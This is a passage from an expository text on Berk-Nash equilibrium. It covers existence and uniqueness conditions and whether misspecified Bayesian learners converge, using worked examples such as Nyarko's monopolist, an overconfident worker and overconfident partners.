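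## Existence and uniqueness

A finite game has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium if the players' models satisfy three conditions, but it may have more than one. Whether it does depends largely on how the best-fitting beliefs change with the players' behaviour.

### Conditions on the models

Esponda and Pouzo impose these conditions on each player's set of parameters, Θ:

- Θ is closed and bounded.
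- The probabilities that a model gives to consequences vary continuously with θ.
- Every θ in Θ either gives a positive probability to everything that can happen, or has other parameters arbitrarily close to it that do. Esponda and Pouzo describe this as a "richness" condition.

*Every game with finitely many players, states, signals, actions and consequences that meets these conditions has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies.*

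Esponda and Pouzo show why richness matters with an example that has two actions and two models. The same probabilities could describe a shop that sends parcels by courier A, which is late a quarter of the time, or courier B, which is late three quarters of the time. Suppose that A charges £1 more per parcel and that a late parcel costs the shop £4. The shop considers only two models. In one, A is never late and B is late three quarters of the time, so A is cheaper (£1 against £3). In the other, both are late a quarter of the time, so B is cheaper (£1 against £2).

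If the shop uses A at all, some of A's parcels arrive late, which is impossible under the first model. The first model's divergence is then infinite, so the second fits best and the shop should use only B. But if the shop uses only B, three quarters of its parcels are late, so the first model fits perfectly and the shop should use only A. So no equilibrium exists, even in mixed strategies.

Adding models close to the first one restores an equilibrium. Suppose the shop also considers models in which A is late with any probability up to 5% and B is late three quarters of the time. In the only equilibrium, the shop sends 71% of its parcels with A. At that share, the model in which A is late 5% of the time and the one in which both are late a quarter of the time fit equally well. If the upper limit is one in a million, the share falls to 16%, and it approaches zero as the limit does.

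Boundedness matters too. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor sees a student perform, praises or criticises them, and then sees them perform again. The two performances are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, so the instructor's reaction has no effect. But the instructor believes that the second performance equals the first plus a constant, which may differ between praise and criticism, and so ignores regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad performances to be followed by more ordinary ones. Criticising an above-average performance, or praising a below-average one, lowers the instructor's payoff by κ times the performance's distance from the average.

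The instructor ends up criticising every performance below some cutoff c. Criticised performances are poor on average and praised ones are good, while the next performance averages zero in both cases. Criticism therefore seems to help and praise seems to harm. At the cutoff, the apparent advantage of criticism must equal its cost:

average praised performance − average criticised performance = κc

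With κ = 2, the cutoff is 0.88 and the instructor criticises 81% of performances instead of half. Esponda and Pouzo put no limit on how large the instructor may think the effects are, and conclude that there is exactly one equilibrium, but this holds only if κ is above 1. Praised performances average more than c and criticised ones less than zero, so the left side always exceeds c. If κ is positive but no more than 1, no cutoff is therefore high enough, and there is no equilibrium. An equilibrium exists again if the instructor rules out effects above some size.

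### Why the usual proof fails

The usual proof of Nash's theorem uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that some strategy profile belongs to the set of best responses to itself. Kakutani's theorem requires the sets of best responses to be convex and to meet some technical conditions. Convexity means that every mix of two best responses is also a best response. This is true in Nash's setting, where each player responds to a single belief, the correct one.

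In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, a player may hold any belief over the best-fit set, and two strategies may be best responses to different beliefs. For example, suppose a coin is fair, but a player considers only the frequencies 0.25 and 0.75 for Heads, which fit equally well. The player can take 0.6 for certain or bet on Heads or Tails, where a correct bet pays 1. Betting on Heads is the best response to a belief in 0.75, and betting on Tails is the best response to a belief in 0.25. Choosing between the two bets at random is not a best response to any belief, because the player would have to be indifferent between the bets, and each would then be worth only 0.5, less than the certain 0.6.

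Esponda and Pouzo solve this problem by looking for a fixed point in beliefs instead of strategies. Their proof has four steps.

1. Give each player a small random bonus for each action, which only that player sees, just before choosing. John Harsanyi introduced this device in 1973. Exact ties between actions now almost never happen, so a belief determines how likely the player is to take each action, and these probabilities vary continuously with the belief.
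2. Start from any belief for each player. The beliefs determine a strategy profile, and the profile determines each player's best-fit set. Now take all the beliefs that put their whole weight on these best-fit sets. This collection is always convex, because a blend of two such beliefs is another one.
3. An extension of Kakutani's theorem by Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg then gives beliefs that belong to the collection they lead to. This is an equilibrium of the game with bonuses.
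4. Let the bonuses shrink to zero. Some sequence of these equilibria converges. Its limit is an equilibrium of the original game, because the probability of any action that is worse by a fixed amount goes to zero, and the limiting beliefs still fit best.

Richness ensures that the beliefs still fit best in the limit. In the courier example, the best-fitting model changes abruptly when the share of parcels sent with A reaches zero, so the argument fails.

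Fudenberg's proof with fictitious adversaries doesn't need bonuses. It treats each player's strategy and belief as two separate choices, and the set of best choices is convex for each.

### A monopolist who has to mix

Nyarko's monopolist shows that even a single decision-maker may need to mix. As before, they charge 2 or 10, really sell 34 or 2 on average, and fit a line a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. If they charge the high price in a share h of periods, and sales vary around their average with a variance of one, the divergence is

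K = ½(1 − h)[34 − (a − 2b)]² + ½h[2 − (a − 10b)]²

Only a = 42 and b = 4 would make both brackets zero, and the monopolist considers neither value possible. The high price seems better when 10(a − 10b) > 2(a − 2b), that is, when a > 12b.

If the monopolist always charges 10, every line with a − 10b = 2 fits perfectly, from a = 33 and b = 3.1 to a = 37 and b = 3.5. All of these lines have a < 12b, so the monopolist would switch to the low price. If the monopolist always charges 2, the best fit has a = 40 and b = 3, and they would switch to the high price.

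If the monopolist uses both prices, no line fits perfectly. As h rises from zero, the best-fitting a stays at 40 and b rises according to

b = (3 + 92h) / (1 + 24h)

until it reaches its limit of 3.5 at h = 1/16. It stays there, and once h passes 1/4, a falls as well. The two prices seem equally good only when a = 12b, which requires b = 10/3 and therefore h = 1/36.

| Share of periods at the high price | Best-fitting sales at price p | Expected revenue at 2 | Expected revenue at 10 |
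|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 − 3p | 68 | 100 |
| 1% | 40 − 3.16p | 67.4 | 83.9 |
| 1/36, or 2.8% | 40 − 3.33p | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 5% | 40 − 3.45p | 66.2 | 54.5 |
| 25% | 40 − 3.5p | 66 | 50 |
| 100% | 37 − 3.5p, among others | 60 | 20 |

Someone with a fixed belief never needs to randomise, because if two actions tie, either one alone is just as good. The monopolist has to randomise, because the two prices tie only if it charges both. If it charged only the low price, the new data would make the high price look better.

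The monopolist's actual revenue averages (35 × 68 + 20)/36, or about 66.7 per period. This is exactly what they expect, because the best-fitting slope makes the errors in predicted revenue average to zero. The monopolist could earn 68 by always charging the low price, but their total revenue gives them no reason to suspect this.

The bonuses in the existence proof have little effect here. If the difference between the two bonuses follows a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of 1.8, the equilibrium share of high prices is 3.30%. With a standard deviation of 0.18 the share is 2.83%, and as the standard deviation goes to zero it approaches 1/36, or 2.78%.

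### Infinitely many states and players

In a Markov decision process, today's action affects tomorrow's circumstances, as when a household decides how much to save. In 2021 Esponda and Pouzo extended Berk-Nash equilibrium to these problems, adding the condition that the long-run distribution of states stays constant, and proved that an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues, 2022) extended the theorem to actions that vary continuously within limits and to unbounded states, such as wealth.

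The finite proof doesn't carry over directly to infinite problems. The likelihood ratios between two models can be unbounded, as they are between two normal distributions with different variances. Payoffs can be unbounded too, and then the value of future payoffs may not be well defined. Anderson and colleagues use nonstandard analysis, which works with infinitely large and infinitely small numbers, to treat an infinite problem as if it were finite, apply the known theorem and translate the result back. For unbounded states they assume, among other things, that the state doesn't drift to infinity and that payoffs grow at most in proportion to it.

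One of their examples shows why drift matters. Tomorrow's state is A times today's plus normal noise, and the agent has no decision to make. If A is 0.9 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the state settles into a distribution with a standard deviation of about 2.3. If A is 1 or more, the spread grows forever, so there is no steady state and therefore no Berk-Nash equilibrium, even though the agent's models include the true one.

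Anderson and colleagues also apply their theorem to a household that saves part of its wealth. Suppose the household's investments do well just after periods when it is keenest to spend. It saves little in those periods, so saving looks less productive than it is. The household thinks its wish to spend and its luck with investments are unrelated, so it underestimates the return on saving and saves too little.

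Exact equilibria can fail to exist when there are infinitely many players. *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games* covers games in which each player has zero weight and only the shares of players taking each action matter. For example, suppose the players are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and a group's share is its long-run frequency in the list, so every finite group has a share of zero. Player n wants to go to a party exactly when a share of less than 1/n of all players goes. If the share who go is zero, everybody wants to go, so the share would be one. If it is positive, only finitely many players want to go, so the share would be zero. The game therefore has no equilibrium, even if the players know the true share.

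The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, approximate equilibria exist in which players best-respond exactly to beliefs that may be off by a small amount ε. In the party example, everyone can believe that a share ε of the players goes. Only finitely many then go, so the true share is zero, which is within ε of their belief. In 1973 David Schmeidler proved that exact Nash equilibria exist if the players form a continuum, like the points on a line, and one considers only measurable groups of them.

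### When there is more than one equilibrium

The monopolist has a range of equilibria if they can charge any price from 2 to 10. Suppose that average sales are really 42 − 4p at every price p. For given a and b the best price is a/(2b), so the monopolist no longer has any reason to mix. But if they always charge the same price, they see only one point on the demand curve, and many lines pass through it. The price p is the best price on one of those lines, the one with b = 42/p − 4 and a = 84 − 8p. Both values lie within the monopolist's limits for every price from 5.6 to 6, so all these prices are equilibria, but the most profitable price, 5.25, is not.

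There can also be several equilibria when only one parameter fits best. The overconfident worker, who blames the job for disappointing output, estimates the value of effort at (1 + a)/(2 + a), which rises with effort a. Suppose the worker can only choose between an effort of 0 and an effort of 1, which costs 0.6. Making no effort is an equilibrium because it leads to an estimate of 0.5, below the cost, and making the effort is another because it leads to an estimate of 0.67, above the cost. Making the effort in 40% of weeks is also an equilibrium, since it leads to an estimate of exactly 0.6.

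An underconfident worker who thinks their ability is 0.5 when it is really 1 estimates the value of effort at 2 if they never make an effort and at 1.33 if they always do. If effort costs 1.6, the only equilibrium is to make the effort one week in seven. When a player chooses between two actions and a single parameter fits best, there is only one equilibrium if an action always looks worse the more often the player takes it, as the high price does to the monopolist.

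If effort can be set at any level, the worker chooses the level at which its marginal cost equals its estimated value. Several conditions guarantee that there is only one such level.

*Convex marginal cost.* As effort increases, the overconfident worker's estimate rises from 0.5 towards 1 at a decreasing rate. If marginal cost starts below 0.5, rises at a constant or increasing rate and eventually exceeds 1, it equals the estimate at exactly one effort, the only equilibrium. The cost a²/2 meets this condition. If marginal cost is instead 1.5a up to an effort of 0.4, then rises by only 0.05 per unit of effort up to 2, and by 1 per unit after that, efforts of 0.39, 0.55 and 2.07 are all equilibria.

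There is at most one equilibrium if the best response is a contraction. This means that, for any two levels of effort, the best responses to the resulting estimates differ by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of the gap between those levels. Equilibrium effort is the best response to the estimates it produces, so two different equilibria would have to be closer together than they are. When effort a costs a²/2, the fraction is at most one quarter. The argument also works with several players if the bound applies to all their responses together.

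Esponda and Pouzo's model of a taxpayer who believes the tax rate is fixed has only one equilibrium if the tax and the cost of effort are both smooth and convex. This is because more effort raises the taxpayer's estimate of the rate, and a higher estimate makes effort less attractive.

In games with several players, no condition on the models alone can guarantee a unique Berk-Nash equilibrium. Many such games have several Nash equilibria, and all of them are Berk-Nash equilibria when the players' models contain the truth.

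### Auctions with novice bidders

Existence is easier to prove for data-driven equilibrium in one respect. The records give novices a single estimate of the rival's bids for each value, and that estimate varies continuously with how people bid. Novices therefore respond to one belief, as players do in Nash's setting. If there are finitely many signals and bids, as when bidders must bid in whole pounds, the usual proof shows that an equilibrium exists, possibly in mixed strategies.

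Jehiel and Mierendorff use continuous signals and bids and consider only pure strategies. That case is harder because a tiny increase in a bid can change the result abruptly if the rival often makes the same bid. They don't prove a general existence or uniqueness theorem, but look for equilibria in which bidders of the same kind follow the same rule and bid more when their forecasts are better.

A second-price auction with two possible values and only novices has just one candidate equilibrium. A rival who makes the same bid must have the same forecast, so the formula for the novice's bid has one solution for each forecast. The candidate is an equilibrium if its bids rise with the forecast, as they do when high forecasts tend to occur together. If some bidders are rational, a rival who makes the same bid may have either of two forecasts. The novice's bidding rule then satisfies a differential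 equation, which Jehiel and Mierendorff solve numerically for particular distributions.

Second-price auctions also have very different equilibria. Suppose the bidder in the first position always bids £1,000, the most the kiosk licence can be worth, and the bidder in the second always bids zero. The second bidder could win only by paying £1,000, and the first wins for free. Novices learn nothing about their own value from the records, because the rival's bid is always the same. So this is a data-driven equilibrium for any share of rational bidders. Jehiel and Mierendorff's inefficiency result for second-price auctions excludes such cases by assuming that rational bidders bid their expected value.

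In a first-price auction with bidders of only one kind, the bidding rule solves a linear differential equation, and only one solution starts from a bid of zero. With both kinds there are two linked equations, which break down at that starting point. That is why Jehiel and Mierendorff couldn't compute this case, and their claim that the symmetric equilibrium is inefficient assumes that this equilibrium exists. Their main theorem is only that no simple auction has an efficient equilibrium, so it doesn't need this assumption.

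## Whether learning leads to equilibrium

A game can have a Berk-Nash equilibrium that its players never reach. To find out where players end up, economists model how they learn from one round to the next. In each round, a player

1. takes the action with the highest expected payoff under their current belief,
2. observes the consequence, and
3. updates the belief by Bayes' rule.

The player starts with a prior that puts some weight near every parameter in Θ, assumes the environment is stable, and doesn't try to influence the others' later play. The assumption of stability becomes accurate only if play settles. Esponda and Pouzo note in their 2026 chapter that a player who knew how the others learn could try to manipulate them, and that the resulting steady state need not even be a Nash equilibrium.

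### If play settles

Esponda and Pouzo's main result in their 2016 paper justifies Berk-Nash equilibrium as a description of long-run play. Esponda and Pouzo give players the small random bonuses from the existence proof, so that the probability of each action varies smoothly with a player's belief.

*If there is a positive probability that the players' choice probabilities settle on a profile σ, then σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium of the game with bonuses.*

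The proof has four steps.

1. If choice probabilities approach σ, the share of rounds with each signal and action approaches the share that σ implies. The average log-likelihood ratio between the truth and a model θ then approaches K(σ, θ). Unlike in Berk's setting, the rounds aren't independent, but nobody can predict the random part of a round's result from earlier rounds, so it still averages out.
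2. As in Berk's theorem, the weight on parameters outside any neighbourhood of Θ(σ) therefore shrinks to zero.
3. Beliefs may keep moving within Θ(σ). But one can always pick out an infinite sequence of rounds in which they approach some limit μ, which has all its weight on Θ(σ).
4. In each of these rounds, the choice probabilities were optimal for the belief at the time. Since they vary continuously with beliefs, σ is optimal for μ.

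The proof needs the richness condition on the players' models, as the example of the shop and its two couriers shows. Suppose the shop tries courier A and a parcel arrives late. This has zero probability under the model in which A is never late, so Bayes' rule eliminates that model for good. The shop then believes the other model, in which both couriers are late a quarter of the time, and uses B, the cheaper one, from then on. Three quarters of its parcels arrive late, as the eliminated model predicted. Play therefore settles on B, but this is not a Berk-Nash equilibrium because the eliminated model fits the results better than the one the shop believes.

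Even with the condition, the theorem doesn't guarantee that play settles. Nash equilibrium is a special case of Berk-Nash equilibrium, and in 1993 James Jordan found a game in which players fail to learn it from a wide range of starting points. Economists have general proofs of convergence to Nash equilibrium only for certain classes of games, such as those in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

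Esponda and Pouzo also prove a partial converse. Players can reach a Berk-Nash equilibrium of the game with bonuses from some starting beliefs if the equilibrium is weakly identified, meaning that all the best-fitting parameters give the same predictions for the actions taken, and if players may make mistakes that shrink to zero over time. The players are convinced early on that the equilibrium strategy is right and keep to it unless they see strong evidence against it. The result gives little reason to expect any particular equilibrium, since the starting beliefs and the mistakes are chosen to lead there.

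### Two meanings of a mixed steady state

With random bonuses, each choice depends on that round's bonuses, and the mixture that play settles on describes how likely each action is before the player sees the bonuses. All the probabilities in a round come from the belief held in that round, so one limiting belief supports the whole mixture.

Without bonuses, the mixture can describe how often a player takes each action over many rounds. The player has a definite preference in each round, but it changes as data come in, so actions taken at different times may rest on different beliefs. If the steady state is weakly identified, this makes no difference, because all beliefs on Θ(σ) agree about the actions the player takes, and a single belief therefore justifies them all. If it isn't, the frequencies can settle on a mixture that is not a Berk-Nash equilibrium. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian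 Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) showed that the limit must still meet a weaker condition, which the 2026 chapter calls generalised Berk-Nash equilibrium. Every action the player takes must be a best response to some belief on Θ(σ), but the belief may differ from one action to another.

For example, suppose a player can take 0.6 for certain or bet on which side of a coin an opponent will show, where a correct bet pays 1. The player believes that the opponent shows Heads either 25% or 75% of the time, whatever the bet, and at first considers the two equally likely. In fact the opponent can often read the player's face, and when the player bets, shows the side the player did not bet on 60% of the time. When the player takes the certain 0.6, the opponent tosses the coin to choose a side.

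Once Heads has come up one more time than Tails, the player puts the odds at 3 to 1 that the chance of Heads is 75% rather than 25%. A bet on Heads then seems to be worth 0.625, which is more than 0.6, so the player bets on Heads. The same holds for Tails, so the player bets on whichever side is ahead and takes the 0.6 only when the counts are level. The opponent's skill tends to bring the counts back together, and over time the player bets on Heads in 5/12 of the rounds, on Tails in another 5/12, and takes the 0.6 in the remaining sixth.

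Overall, Heads and Tails come up equally often, so the two models fit equally well. Each bet is a best response to near-certainty of one of the models, and taking the 0.6 is a best response to equal weights. The frequencies are therefore a generalised Berk-Nash equilibrium, but not an ordinary one, because no single belief makes both bets optimal. The only ordinary equilibrium is to take the 0.6 every time, which would also be the best choice. The player's bets win 40% of the time, and the player earns 0.43 per round on average.

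### Which single actions can last

If this player took the 0.6 in every round, the opponent would toss the coin, and the odds between the two models would wander, as they do for Berk's observer of a fair coin. Eventually the player would be confident enough in one model to bet. So a player can be unable to settle on an action even though it is a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, study one decision-maker with finitely many actions and consequences, who may or may not care about the future. They show that if the decision-maker's actions converge, the limit must be what they call a uniform Berk-Nash equilibrium. Roughly, when several models fit best but make different predictions for the action, the action must be justifiable under each of those predictions, because beliefs will favour each of them at some point.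 Taking the 0.6 does not meet this condition.

Fudenberg and colleagues also prove that the uniformly stable actions are exactly those that form uniformly strict Berk-Nash equilibria. An equilibrium of this kind is uniformly strict if its action is the only best response to every belief over the models that fit best when the player always takes it. The action is uniformly stable if we can make the probability that the player eventually always takes it as close to one as we like, by starting the player's beliefs close enough to those models.

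The example of the overconfident worker, who here can only make an effort at a cost of 0.6 or make none, shows why strictness leads to stability. When the worker makes no effort, the estimated value of effort approaches 0.5, which is below the cost. A worker whose estimate is close to 0.5 therefore makes no effort, and the results push the estimate towards 0.5. Bad luck may occasionally push it the other way, but as data accumulate, luck is less and less likely to push it past 0.6. Always making the effort is also uniformly strict, since it leads to an estimate of 0.67, which is above the cost.

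Stability only concerns players whose initial beliefs are close to those that support the equilibrium. The player who can stay out or go into a venture that succeeds 60% of the time, and who considers success rates of 60% and 10% possible, is an example. Going in is uniformly strict because the results would confirm the 60% rate. But a player who cares only about the current round and starts with a probability of 0.9 on the 10% rate never goes in, and so never sees those results.

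This can't happen if the player believes that their actions don't affect what they observe. In that case, Fudenberg and colleagues prove that every uniformly strict equilibrium has a positive probability of becoming permanent from any starting belief that puts some weight near every model. Suppose a class is attentive 70% of the time in lively lessons and 30% of the time in dull ones. The teacher thinks attention depends only on the pupils, and prepares lively lessons when expecting the class to be attentive more than half the time. A teacher who starts out expecting 60% may meet a few inattentive classes by chance, switch to dull lessons, and then see 30% attention for the rest of their career. Another teacher with the same starting belief may be luckier and give lively lessons for ever.

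### How often each action occurs

Play doesn't always settle on one action. The monopolist who can charge 2 or 10 and fits a straight line to demand has no equilibrium with a single price, so by the theorem on settled play the price can't converge. Nyarko had shown this directly in 1991, in a model where the monopolist switches between the two prices forever. Nyarko also showed that a monopolist whose models include the true demand does settle on the best price.

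The share of periods at each price can still converge. Esponda and colleagues study these shares with a method that describes how past frequencies determine future ones. Let σₜ be the frequencies of actions after t rounds. One more round changes them by

σₜ₊₁ − σₜ = (aₜ₊₁ − σₜ) / (t + 1)

where aₜ₊₁ is a list with a one for the action just taken and zeros for the others. The action depends on the belief, and after many rounds the belief lies close to the set of models that fit best given the frequencies so far. This holds whether or not the frequencies converge. So the belief drops out, and the frequencies alone determine which way they move next:

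rate of change of σ = (a best response to some belief on Θ(σ)) − σ

This is a differential inclusion rather than a differential equation, because σ can move in several directions when a player is indifferent between several best responses. Time in the formula advances by 1/t in round t, because the longer the record, the less each new round changes it.

For the monopolist, let h be the share of periods at the high price. Below 1/36 the high price looks better, so h rises at the rate 1 − h. Above 1/36 the low price looks better, so h falls at the rate h. From any starting point, h moves to 1/36 and stays there, and Esponda and colleagues' results imply that the actual share converges to 1/36 with probability one. A monopolist who began with 100 periods at the high price would then charge the low price for about 3,500 periods, until the high price made up one period in 36. After that, without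 random variation in sales, the monopolist would charge the high price once every 36 periods. Random variation makes the timing irregular but doesn't change the share.

The same method shows which mixtures are unstable. The overconfident worker with two effort levels has a third equilibrium, in which they make the effort in 40% of weeks. If the share is slightly higher, effort looks worthwhile and the share rises towards one, and if it is slightly lower, the share falls towards zero. Esponda and colleagues prove that frequencies converge to such a "repelling" equilibrium with probability zero. More generally, they show that the player settles on a single action when a single number θ describes the player's models, higher actions lead to higher estimates of θ, and higher estimates lead to higher actions. The result also requires that there is always a unique best-fitting value of θ and that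 every equilibrium with a single action is strict.

If there is a single number to learn and one best fit, beliefs settle even if actions don't, as long as there are only finitely many equilibrium beliefs. The estimate can move only up or down, by a rule that depends on its current value, so it can't cycle. Esponda and colleagues construct an example with three actions in which there is more to learn and beliefs do cycle. A simplified version follows.

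A shopkeeper displays a red, blue or green coat each day, and the townspeople wear whatever colour is in the window. The shopkeeper thinks the display doesn't affect what people wear, and estimates the town's taste from how often people have worn each colour. In the order red, blue, green, red, they expect to earn 1 by showing the colour after the one people wear, 0 by showing the same colour, and −2 by showing the colour before it. The only equilibrium is to show each colour a third of the time. But if the shopkeeper has shown one colour even slightly more than the others, the imbalance grows. Eventually they show red for a long spell, then blue for twice as long, then green for twice as long as that, and so on. Each colour makes up 4/7 of all days so far at the end of its spell, but only 1/7 by the time its next spell begins, so the frequencies never converge.

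The method also covers players who care about later rounds, but the inclusion is difficult to solve when there are many actions. The method alone also can't rule out convergence to an unstable equilibrium, so Esponda and colleagues needed a separate argument for repelling equilibria.

### Whether beliefs settle

One can also follow the beliefs directly. If the model is correct, a standard argument shows that they converge. The average of a Bayesian's possible beliefs tomorrow, weighted by how likely the Bayesian thinks each one is, equals today's belief. A process with this property is called a martingale, and a martingale that stays within bounds converges, so every Bayesian is sure that their beliefs will settle. If the model is wrong, observations don't occur with the probabilities the Bayesian expects, so the argument no longer guarantees convergence. For example, someone who thinks a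 coin's chance of heads must be either 25% or 75% is sure that their beliefs will settle, but they never will if the coin is fair.

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, partly repair the argument. They compare two models, θ and θ′, by the odds of θ′ against θ, raised to some power q above zero. Each observation y after action x multiplies this quantity by the q-th power of the likelihood ratio. If the average of that factor under the true distribution is at most one,

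E[ ( Q(y | x, θ′) / Q(y | x, θ) )^q ] ≤ 1

then the quantity never rises on average. It also can't be negative, and a process with these two properties converges.

The power q is needed because a better-fitting model can fail the condition when q is 1. For a fair coin, 0.6 fits better than 0.3. Heads multiplies the odds of 0.3 against 0.6 by 0.5 and Tails multiplies them by 1.75, so they grow by a factor of 1.125 on average. If the odds are raised to the power 0.2, the factors become 0.87 and 1.12, for an average of 0.994, which is below 1. Whenever one model has a smaller divergence than another, the condition holds for some small enough q. The argument also bounds the probability that luck overturns a belief. If the odds of 0.3 against 0.6 start at 1 to 1,000, the probability that they ever reach 1 to 1 is at most 0.001 to the power 0.2, or about one quarter.

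With this condition, Frick and colleagues can tell whether near-certainty of a particular model is stable, even when the Kullback-Leibler divergence is inconclusive. In one of their examples, a person wants to know how talented they are. Their talent θ is either 0.3 or 0.6. Each week they choose how thoroughly to test it, a number a between 0 and 1, and receive good news with probability aθ + β. Here β is the probability of good news unrelated to talent, such as compliments from polite friends. It is really 0.21, but the person is sure that it is 0.20. More thorough tests take more effort, so the person tests less as they become more certain of their talent, and not at all when they are completely certain.

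If the person stopped testing, both levels of talent would predict the same news. Being certain of either level is therefore a Berk-Nash equilibrium, and the two levels have equal divergences at those points. Whether learning leads to one of these equilibria depends on what happens just before the person stops. The table assumes that the true talent is 0.3.

| Thoroughness of the test | True probability of good news | Prediction if talent is 0.3 | Prediction if talent is 0.6 | Better fit |
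|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 35% | 50% | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 24% | 23% | 26% | 0.3 |
| 0.02 | 21.6% | 20.6% | 21.2% | 0.6 |

Thorough tests provide evidence for the truth. But as the person becomes nearly certain that their talent is 0.3, they test so little that the news reveals almost nothing about their talent, while their friends remain politer than expected. The unexplained compliments then fit a talent of 0.6 better than 0.3, so belief in 0.3 is unstable. Near-certainty of 0.6 is stable because the person again hardly tests, and the compliments support what they already believe.

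Frick and colleagues prove that in this environment beliefs converge to the highest possible talent, whatever the person's true talent and initial belief. This happens however small the error about β is, because the tests eventually become uninformative enough for the error to dominate. But the result concerns the limit, and with a tiny error a person of low talent may hold roughly the right belief for a very long time before a run of luck leads them to the wrong one.

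Most of these results assume that there are finitely many models and that the player's actions vary continuously with beliefs when the player is nearly certain. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove convergence in a different setting, where the player's starting belief and the noise in their observations are both normally distributed.

### Limits on play that need not settle

Long-run play can be partly described without knowing whether it converges. Esponda and Pouzo (2025), in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, do this using self-justified sets of actions. A set is self-justified if every action in it is a best response to some belief that best fits data generated by play within the set. The Berk-Nash rationalisable actions are those in the largest such set. One finds it by starting with all the actions and repeatedly removing those that no data from play of the remaining actions could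 justify.

*With probability one, every action that players take infinitely often is rationalisable in this sense.*

This is enough to show that effort converges to equilibrium for the overconfident worker who can choose any effort a at a cost of a²/2. Effort a leads to an estimate of (1 + a)/(2 + a), and the worker chooses an effort equal to the estimate. A mixture of efforts leads to an estimate between those of the lowest and the highest. Whatever the worker does, the estimate therefore ends up between 0.5 and 1, and so does effort. Efforts in that range lead only to estimates between 0.6 and 0.667. The next rounds narrow the range to between 0.615 and 0.625, and then to between 0.618 and 0.619. Only the equilibrium effort, 0.618, remains after every round, so effort must converge to it from any starting belief.

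Rationalisability rules out neither price for Nyarko's monopolist, because data from either price alone justify charging the other. Finding how often the monopolist charges each price requires the differential inclusion.

Esponda and Pouzo show that, when the players' models are correct, their new concept coincides with ordinary rationalisability in two-player games and is stricter in some larger games. Ordinary rationalisability removes actions that are not best responses to any belief about what reasonable opponents would do.

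### Players who look ahead

Players who care about the future may take an action that looks worse today because they expect to learn from it, and this can help them. For example, the player who stays out of the venture because they put a weight of 0.9 on the pessimistic success rate would enter for a while if they were patient enough, and would discover that it is profitable.

The theorem on settled play still holds if the steady state is weakly identified, meaning that all the best-fitting models make the same predictions about the actions the player takes there. Nothing that happens can then change the player's belief, so the player sees no value in experimenting further with those actions. The actions the player keeps taking are therefore also best for the current round, and the long-run frequencies, if they converge, are a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

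Without weak identification, a patient player may never stop experimenting. In *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (2017), Drew Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Philipp Strack proved that patience can prevent a player's actions from converging even when they would converge if the player cared only about the present.

Each week a trader can buy coffee, buy tea or leave their money in the bank, which pays 0.2. The trader is sure that one of the two goods earns 1 a week on average and the other loses 1, but doesn't know which. In fact both lose 0.1 on average. Weekly results vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1, and the trader sees only the result of what they bought.

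An average loss of 0.1 on coffee is closer to a loss of 1 than to a gain of 1, so a trader who buys coffee gradually comes to believe that tea is the good one, and buying tea has the opposite effect. A trader who thinks only about this week uses the bank whenever their weight on each theory is between 0.4 and 0.6. Sooner or later their belief lands in that range, after which they learn nothing more and stay with the bank permanently, which happens to be the best choice.

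A patient trader buys coffee or tea even in the middle range. If the two theories are equally likely, buying one of the goods for a week is expected to earn 0.2 less than using the bank. But the trader expects the result to be informative enough to raise their earnings to about 0.68 a week from then on. Anyone who gives next week at least half as much weight as this week finds this worthwhile and never uses the bank. They switch between coffee and tea for ever, losing 0.1 a week on average and always expecting the next few results to show which theory is right.

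## Players who misjudge one another's models

A player in a game has to learn about the other players as well as the environment. For simplicity, many applications of Berk-Nash equilibrium assume that players know how often the others take each action and are wrong only about the environment.

In their 2026 chapter, Esponda and Pouzo justify this assumption for games in which everyone sees every action. Each player can count the others' actions, as in fictitious play, although the counts are misleading while everyone is still learning. If a partner's efforts in three successive years are 1, 0.67 and 0.58, a player who expects the average, 0.75, in the fourth year will expect too much. The error disappears if play settles, so it affects the path of play but not the equilibrium.

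Ba and Gindin (2021), in *A Multi-Agent Model of Misspecified Learning with Overconfidence*, study players who don't make this error. Their players see all past efforts and results, know how each rates their own ability, and work out each period what the other will do. The steady states are the same as when players count correctly, because nobody's effort changes in a steady state.

### Two overconfident partners

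Esponda and Pouzo use a version of Ba and Gindin's game in which two partners choose efforts a₁ and a₂. Each partner receives

output = (ability + a₁ + a₂ + a₁a₂) × θ + noise

and pays the cost of their own effort, c(a). The product a₁a₂ means that one partner's effort makes the other's more productive. As with the overconfident worker who works alone, θ measures how much the project rewards ability and effort. The partners' true joint ability is α* and the true θ is θ*, but both partners are certain that the ability is α, which is higher than α*.

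An extra unit of effort by partner 1 adds (1 + a₂)θ to output, so partner 1 chooses a₁ such that c′(a₁) = (1 + a₂)θ. Write s for a₁ + a₂ + a₁a₂. The best-fitting θ makes expected output equal to actual average output, so (α + s)θ = (α* + s)θ*. Together, these give the equilibrium condition for partner 1:

c′(a₁) = (1 + a₂) × θ* × (α* + s) / (α + s)

The condition for partner 2 is the same with the efforts swapped.

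For example, let the cost of effort be a², let α* and θ* both be 1, and let both partners believe that their ability is 2. They see the same average output and hold the same estimate of θ, so they must choose the same effort a. Then 1 + s = (1 + a)², and the condition becomes

2a = (1 + a)³ / (1 + (1 + a)²)

The only solution is about 0.544. Partners who knew the truth would solve 2a = 1 + a and choose an effort of 1.

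| Situation | Partner 1's effort | Partner 2's effort | Partner 1's estimate of θ | Partner 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both know the truth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Partner 1 is overconfident, partner 2's effort is fixed at 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.78 | 2.95 |
| Both are overconfident and free to adjust | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 2.09 |

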